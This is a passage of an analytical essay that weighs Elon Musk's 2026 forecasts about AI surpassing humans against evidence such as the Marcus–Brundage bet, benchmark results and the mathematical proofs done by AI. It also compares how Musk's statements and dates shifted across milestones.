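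Mathematicians compete to find curves with high ranks, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI helped to take his technique further than people had, but did not produce a better one.

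This is a weak counterexample to the every-task reading. People would be ahead at inventing methods for this problem only if someone working under similar conditions had found a better method than AI did. Elkies had his idea two decades ago, and other mathematicians have had far longer than AI to improve on it.

### Gary Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus has repeatedly offered to bet against Musk's forecasts. In June 2022, after Musk discussed AGI with the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet him $500,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, 2022). In April 2024, Marcus offered $1 million against Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. The investor Damion Hankejh then proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior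 AGI*. Marcus made a second million-dollar offer in 2026. Musk has not responded to either million-dollar offer, but this is weak evidence about his confidence because the sums are tiny for him.

Marcus did find someone to bet against him: Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

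At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men promised to give their stated amounts to charity whoever wins, so the odds are mainly a public record of Brundage's confidence. The deadline happens to match the latest date in the Davos forecast.

In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Results published since then have overtaken that count:

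| Task, shortened | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | No clear public test |
| 2. Do the same for a new novel | No clear public test |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | No clear public test |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably met |
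| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No clear public test |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or for a non-expert | Not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No known example |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No known example |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
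| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

The evidence for task 4 is strong. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost exactly this skill, and GPT-6 Astra mastered it the day after Marcus published his count. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have read a guide to it. The remaining doubt is whether this holds for "almost any" game. Turn-based games give the player time to think, but an AI that thinks for a minute before each move could still lose badly at a fast action game.

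Task 10 has advanced the most. At the request of mathematicians, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that rely only on theorems already in computer libraries or reachable with a little extra reading. An AI would pass by converting 20 out of 20 such papers. Two projects in autumn 2026 were much larger. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how agents did the same in 24 days for a result whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Nobody seems to have run the 20-paper test, but the bet only requires that passing be technically feasible.

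For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since there is no Nobel Prize for it. If it counts, the unit distance proof meets the requirement for little human help, but it is doubtful that the proof shifts a paradigm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a greater achievement, but a mathematician guided it.

Task 6 has a different weakness as a test of whether people are ahead. Experienced programmers also write bugs, so an AI that can't reliably write 10,000 flawless lines may be no worse than the people it works with. FrontierCode shows that the best models often fall short of maintainers' standards on much smaller changes, so they are unlikely to pass Task 6. But an AI could well have to be better than any programmer to pass it.

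Four of the tasks (1, 2, 3 and 5) are harder to score, because there appears to be no public test of a 2026 model that matches what the bet demands. "Approximately zero" may be right as a count of demonstrations, but that doesn't mean AI would fail the tasks. A model can read a new novel in seconds and usually answer sensible questions about it, and a program can check whether the cases in a legal brief exist. The requirements containing the words "reliably" and "without" are the difficult ones. Marcus's first example of what smart people can usually do and machines can't is "not make stuff up", and one invented quotation is enough to spoil an obituary.

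By this count, AI has probably done two of the ten tasks and arguably a third, well short of eight with a year to go. The bet also lets the judges use about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work to help AI with each task.

Marcus himself called GPT-6 Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed that it builds explicit models of how a game works, an approach he had spent nearly a decade urging developers to try. He still expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, and thinks the main unknown is how robust the new ability is. ARC Prize agrees that the games are a narrow test, with fixed rules and definite goals.

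### Prize-level writing and physical work

Great writing is probably the best remaining example of something a few people do better than any AI. Every year a jury picks Pulitzer-calibre books written by people, but no AI is known to have written one with little human help.

*Hurtling through 2026*, a scorecard of one forecaster's predictions, includes a more modest test of the same kind. An AI would have to turn a one-paragraph prompt into either a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey* or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. In August 2026, the two AI models that helped with the scoring agreed that this was "pretty clearly not met yet".

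Literature is difficult to use as a counterexample because readers disagree about quality, and knowing that a machine wrote a book may change how they judge it. A fair comparison would give experienced judges new books by leading novelists and by AI without telling them which were which. Until somebody runs one, supporters of the forecast can say that AI's inferiority is unproven. But there is even less evidence that AI is better than the best novelist, which it would have to be if the forecast covers every task.

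People also remain far ahead at most physical work. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says that no humanoid robot in use is "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet because they didn't want the outcome to depend on advances in hardware. They excluded, for example, making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, a task Marcus had proposed earlier.

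Dexterity isn't intelligence, so most of this gap isn't relevant to the Davos forecast. But some of the work in an unfamiliar kitchen is mental, such as guessing where the pans are and noticing that the oil is about to burn. A test could examine that part by having a person follow the AI's instructions. Musk made a similar distinction in August 2026, when he limited a new prediction to digital work.

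## How Musk restated his timeline during 2026

Musk made at least eight statements about AI's progress between April and November 2026, including the August prediction about digital work. In some he expected AI to overtake people in 2027, 2028 or later, and in others he wrote that the decisive moment had already come. As reported, none of them refers to his Davos forecast, so it is unclear whether he was revising it or talking about something else.

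| Date in 2026 | What he said | When | Compared with the Davos forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | AI will "probably" be as smart as, or smarter than, any human (reports differ) | "As soon as next year" | Weaker: 2026 has gone, and 2027 is no longer a limit |
| 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | Already | Stronger, if "singularity" has its usual meaning |
| 23 July | AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" | In about five years | About a different milestone, all of humanity |
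| 31 August | AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level | By the end of 2027 | Stronger: same outer date, harder milestone |
| 14 September | AGI will be Grok 5 | No date | Weaker: nothing to miss |
| About 22 September | AI "will beat all fields" | By the end of 2027, "or maybe 2028" | Harder milestone, later outer date |
| 22 November | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Already | Stronger, if "super intelligence" has its usual meaning |
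| 28 November | "Yes", the singularity has come | Already | As on 22 July |

### The court testimony

On 28 April Musk testified in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015. He accuses its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission. Musk's lawyer asked him about his views on AI.

Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for the technology site The Verge, reported the fullest version of his answer. Musk defined AGI as the point when AI becomes "as smart as any human — arguably smarter than any human" and said it was getting close. He guessed that AI would probably be "as smart as any human as soon as next year". AIChief's *AI to match human intellect by next year* repeats the sentence and credits The Verge.

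Other reports used the word "smarter". Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, quotes Musk as guessing that AI will "probably be smarter than any human" next year, with an ellipsis before the last two words. The Philadelphia Inquirer's Associated Press story, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), also uses "smarter than any human". A later AP story, Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), uses "as smart as" for his definition and "smarter than" for his forecast. Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) says only that he thought the day was "approaching fast".

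None of these reports quotes the court's official transcript, and live reports are not exact. For example, Lopatto and Robertson reported Musk saying that AI in 2026 is "scary smart", while Wang reported "very smart". We also can't simply count the reports on each side, because Wang's page shares two whole sentences with the Associated Press story, so the two may not be independent.

The answer makes little difference. On the overall reading, an AI whose average keeps rising will pass the best person soon after matching them. On the every-task reading, the wording matters only for tasks that people can already do perfectly, because an AI can't do better than perfect.

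Musk's definition of AGI matters more, because it makes AGI almost the same thing as the AI in his Davos forecast and sets a much higher bar than the usual definition. The Jamaica Gleaner story describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans "at many tasks", which AI had done years before the trial. So when Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, he was not necessarily claiming that it had met Musk's definition.

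Musk also changed the date. At Davos, he said such AI might exist by the end of 2026 and would exist no later than the end of 2027. In court, the earliest year he mentioned was 2027, and he gave no limit. If we take "no later than" to mean 95% and "probably" to mean 75%, as before, the testimony is the safer forecast. If such AI doesn't exist by the end of 2027, the testimony gets a Brier score of 0.56, against 0.90 for the Davos forecast. If it does exist, the testimony scores slightly worse, at 0.06 against 0.0025.

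Musk may not have changed his mind about 2027. Suppose "might" meant 40% at Davos, the median answer in Kucharski's quiz. With a 95% chance by the end of 2027, that leaves 55% for 2027 itself, so 2027 was already the more likely year. His April phrase "as soon as next year" suggests that he had dropped the 40% chance for 2026, with eight months of the year left.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also gave him a reason to make AGI sound close. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, in his account of OpenAI's early plans, any for-profit arm would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". Such a promise matters more to a jury if AGI seems near. But he had been making similar forecasts for two years before the trial, so the lawsuit can't be the main explanation.

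### All human intelligence in five years

On 23 July *The Economist* published a long interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. Other outlets took three different forecasts from it:

- Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, quotes him directly. AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years.
- Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) makes it a forecast about computing power, with "will" in place of "may".
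- The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in Коммерсантъ's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026), has AI handling any task better than a human within five years.

Ingham's version is the best evidence because it is in Musk's own words. In Kommersant's version, the forecast would cover every task and have a date of 2031, which is three or four years later than the date Musk himself gave for "all fields" two months afterwards.

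The forecast therefore restates Musk's third claim at Davos, that AI would "probably" be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. Musk now used the weaker word "may", and five years from July 2026 is July 2031, at or just beyond the end of that range.

"The sum of human intelligence" is also ambiguous. It could mean what all people can achieve by working together, which is far harder to beat than any one person. Beating the sum could be easier than that if it means everyone's individual ability added up. Ten billion copies of an AI as smart as the average adult would exceed the total for eight billion people, even though no copy would be smarter than a good student.

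Musk may have meant something like that addition. Marcus quotes an April 2024 interview in which Musk said that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed all humans in five years. Advanced Television's version, which is about computing power, is similar. An AI company could reach that milestone by buying enough chips, without making any single model smarter.

The comparison with 2024 is bad for Musk's record. He said five years in April 2024 and about five years in July 2026, so the predicted date moved back by about the 27 months that had passed. He also said in the 2024 interview that the amount of hardware coming online was growing tenfold at least every nine months. At that rate, it would have grown a thousandfold by the time he spoke to *The Economist*, and the remaining wait should have become much shorter. The hardware may have grown more slowly than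 he said, he may now think the target is further away, or he may just find five years a convenient forecast.

### Digital work, Grok 5 and "all fields"

Musk made his most testable forecast of the year in a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel. He predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) reports that Musk excluded physical work, which he described as "shaping atoms".

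"Anything digital" is close to the every-task reading, because nearly all intellectual tasks that can be fairly graded, from proving a theorem to writing a legal brief, can be done on a computer. The tasks it leaves out are mostly physical or face-to-face, such as calming a frightened patient. The August forecast therefore goes further than the overall reading of the Davos forecast but keeps the same latest date.

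The article's first sentence weakens the claim by saying that AI will "match or exceed" people in "nearly every category" of digital work, which allows for some ties and some failures. The article also lists fields such as accounting, design and customer support, but the list comes from a summary that was circulating on X, so it may not be Musk's.

The Remote Labor Index already tests part of this forecast, because its freelance projects are digital. In July the best AI matched the professional's work on 16.1% of them. Musk's forecast requires AI to outperform even the best professionals on practically all of them by the end of 2027. A rise that large is possible in 17 months, given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in eight, but unlike a forecast that AI "might" be smarter, this one could clearly prove wrong.

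Two weeks later, on 14 September, Musk linked AGI to his own product in several replies reported by the Chinese technology site ITHome (*马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026). He thought Grok 4.9 might be in the same class as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, he pointed to Grok 5 instead.

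Musk's short reply could mean that Grok 5 will be AGI, as the article's headline interprets it, or only that Grok 5 will come close. Either way, he expected Grok to match GPT-6 Astra before it reached AGI. So in mid-September he apparently did not think the best released models were as smart as any human, which is how he had defined AGI in court.

Musk gave no date for this, but in November he predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If Grok 5 also turned out to be AGI by his definition, the Davos forecast would come true in early 2027, well before the latest date he had given. He was advertising a product, though, and no one outside the company had tested it.

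Around 22 September, Musk replied to François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In 2021 Chollet had predicted that nearly every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this timeline "conservative" and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest".

They made different predictions. Mehta explains that Chollet expected computing to become a basic tool of every science, much as software has become for Walmart and FedEx without turning them into software companies. A biologist who depends on AI all day fits Chollet's prediction, even if she remains better at biology than the AI. "Beat" suggests that the AI is better than she is. Mehta notes that "beat" is open to interpretation, and that if it only means becoming an essential tool, the change is already under way.

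Musk's September forecast was for a year later than the one he had made three weeks before. He may have become more cautious, but the September milestone was also wider, so it could reasonably have a later date. Chollet's examples included chemistry, biology and archaeology, which require physical work such as handling samples and digging, and Musk had left such work out of the August forecast. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict with each other or with the one from Davos, because an AI could become smarter than any human overall in 2027 and outperform humans in the last remaining field in 2028.

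### Claims that it had already happened

In technology, the *singularity* usually means the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intellect and starts improving itself so fast that people can no longer predict what comes next. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where a formula gives no sensible answer, such as x = 0 in 1/x.

On 22 July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity". By the usual definition, that would mean AI had already surpassed human intellect and his Davos forecast had come true five months early. But in the *Economist* interview, published a day later, he spoke of superintelligent AI as inevitable, according to Advanced Television, which suggests it was still to come. In August and September he gave dates for when AI would beat people.

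Musk was more definite on 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Investment Watch Blog's *Elon Musk* (2026) embeds the post, which confirms its wording and date. In *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post that links to Ticker News, srmanuel (2026) says Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker champion. Neither page reproduces what Boeree had written. Alpöge had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days earlier, which may have prompted the exchange, but Musk's reply doesn't mention mathematics.

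On the same day, according to srmanuel, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about version 15 of Tesla's self-driving software, for which the company claims a 25-fold improvement in safety. A much safer car would not be smarter than any human or impossible to predict. In that post, at least, "singularity" seems to mean little more than astonishing progress.

A third statement by Musk has a clearer basis. RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, reports that he answered "Yes" when the maker of a viral video asked whether the singularity had come. The video counted 333 mathematical problems solved since 1880, 149 of them (45%) in 2026.

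The acceleration is real, but the video's count depends on which problems its maker included. OpenAI's October manuscripts alone covered 372 problems, some only in part, which is more than the video shows for the whole period. Solving these problems also takes only one kind of thinking, so the count supports reading the forecast as "smarter than any human at some tasks" far better than it supports the other readings.

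Musk's answer has a stronger case under the other parts of the definition. AI now does some of the research that improves AI, and in TasteVal it chose experiments more efficiently than the recruited experts. Progress has also become harder to predict. Days before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. But missing one date by nine years doesn't mean they can't foresee anything, and the same forecasters do well on most short-term questions.

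### The government's new name for AI

Between July and November, "superintelligence" also became a term for artificial intelligence. In late September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Kommersant quotes him as saying that "artificial" suggests something not real. In early October Musk backed the change, saying that there would be no more "AI" and that the new term was better.

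Readers of his later posts therefore have to work out whether he meant AI far more capable than the best people or just AI. They can try putting "AI" back into each sentence and seeing whether it still makes sense.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk, in his October posts, thought humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) He could have used "AI" instead of "superintelligence" there without changing the point.

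On 19 October he wrote that many people would be "one-shotted", gaming slang for being defeated by a single blow, by "super persuasive super intelligences", and that he might be one of them. The phrase can again be read as "super persuasive AIs", and existing models could fit that description, since AI had already out-persuaded debate champions by June. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) notes that he did not define the slang or explicitly say that the intelligences were AI. Kommersant's headline presented the post as a prediction that AI would surpass most people's intellect, but an AI could out-argue people without being more intelligent than they are.

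The November post fails the test, so the new name probably doesn't explain it. "Unequivocal AI has arrived" would be a strange announcement in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT made AI a household word, because "unequivocal" and "arrived" only make sense if the thing had been doubtful or absent before. The new name can't explain the July post, which Musk wrote two months before the order.

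If a critic later objects that no superintelligence existed in November 2026, Musk can answer that he was using the official term.

### Three accounts of the changing dates

Gary Marcus accuses Musk of repeatedly making the same forecast and quietly moving its date back. Mehta says the opposite, that Musk keeps bringing the date forward. Musk may also have been giving dates for different milestones, in which case the dates don't conflict.

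To compare them, we have to follow each milestone separately:

| Milestone | Dates Musk gave, in the order he gave them |
|---|---|
| Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025; perhaps 2026 and no later than 2027; probably as soon as 2027 |
| Better than people at everything | 2030 to 2040; perhaps as soon as 2026; by the end of 2027 or maybe 2028 |
| Smarter than all humans together | 2029; 2030 or 2031; about 2031 |

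Marcus's account fits the first and third rows. In two years, Musk's date for AI smarter than any one human has moved from 2025 to 2027, and his date for AI smarter than all of humanity has moved by about as much. Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) quotes him saying in September 2025 that AI "smarter than any single human at anything" was possible "as soon as next year". In court in April 2026, he again said "as soon as next year", which by then meant 2027, and he did not explain the change.

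However, the charge that Musk pushes his dates back as they approach doesn't fit the Davos forecast itself very well. In January he gave the end of 2027 as his limit, and in August, with sixteen months to go, his forecast about digital work set the same date for something harder.

Mehta's account holds only over a long period and only for the second row. In 2017 Musk expected AI to be better than humans at everything between 2030 and 2040. In September 2026 he expected it to surpass humans in all fields by 2028 at the latest, which is 2 to 13 years earlier. But in a September 2025 remark quoted by Axios, which included the words "at anything", he had given an even earlier date for much the same milestone. The September 2026 date is a year or two later than that one.

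The timeline seems to be shrinking partly because people confuse the predicted date with the time left until it. An event predicted for 2030 is 13 years away in 2017 and 4 years away in 2026, even if the prediction never changes. Mehta also writes that Musk moved the date forward at Davos, although Musk's previous forecasts were for 2025 and then 2026.

Differences in milestone best explain the forecasts Musk made after Davos. He gave later dates for harder milestones: AI smarter than any one human by 2027, better at all digital work by the end of 2027, better in all fields by 2028, and smarter than humanity combined around 2031. These differences don't explain why he dropped the 2026 date between January and April, since the court testimony concerned the same milestone as the Davos forecast. They also don't justify the forecasts that expired in 2025.

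It also credits Musk with distinctions he may not have made. He distinguished between one human and all humans at Davos, and between digital and physical work in August, but nothing suggests that he compared "smarter than any human" with "beat all fields" and decided that the second needed another year. He made the forecasts about digital work and "all fields" in short replies on X. The milestones are different, so a critic can't score them as one forecast, but their neat order may be partly accidental.

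### Whether the November claim fits the later dates

In September, Musk expected AI to beat humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. In November, he announced that superintelligence had arrived. Both statements can be true if "super intelligence" means AI that outdoes the best people at some demanding intellectual tasks. AI had unequivocally done that by November, above all in mathematics, and could still need until 2028 to do it in every field. But the term usually means far more than that, and this narrower definition would confirm the Davos forecast only on its weakest reading.

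With the usual meaning, AI far above the best people in nearly all intellectual fields, Musk's November claim is almost certainly false, though it doesn't strictly contradict his earlier dates. "By the end of next year" is a limit, and an event can come early. But Musk would have to believe that in two months AI went from not yet beating people in every field to being far ahead of them in nearly all. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Riemann proof all appeared in those months, but there was no new evidence that AI had overtaken professionals at ordinary paid work, the best novelists at writing or a new employee at learning a job.

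The July post is harder to reconcile with Musk's later statements, because it can't be explained as an early one. He said in it that we were in the singularity, but afterwards gave future dates for AI overtaking people. He also spoke of AGI as still to come. If the singularity requires AI to have surpassed human intellect, he contradicted himself within two months. His statements are consistent only if he uses the word for a period of very rapid change that has begun but not finished, and his remark about Tesla's software suggests that he does.

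The looser meanings are therefore more charitable and probably right. If Musk gives another date for AI smarter than any human in 2027, he did not mean the announcement in its usual sense, because someone who sincerely believes that superintelligence arrived in November 2026 has no reason to give one.
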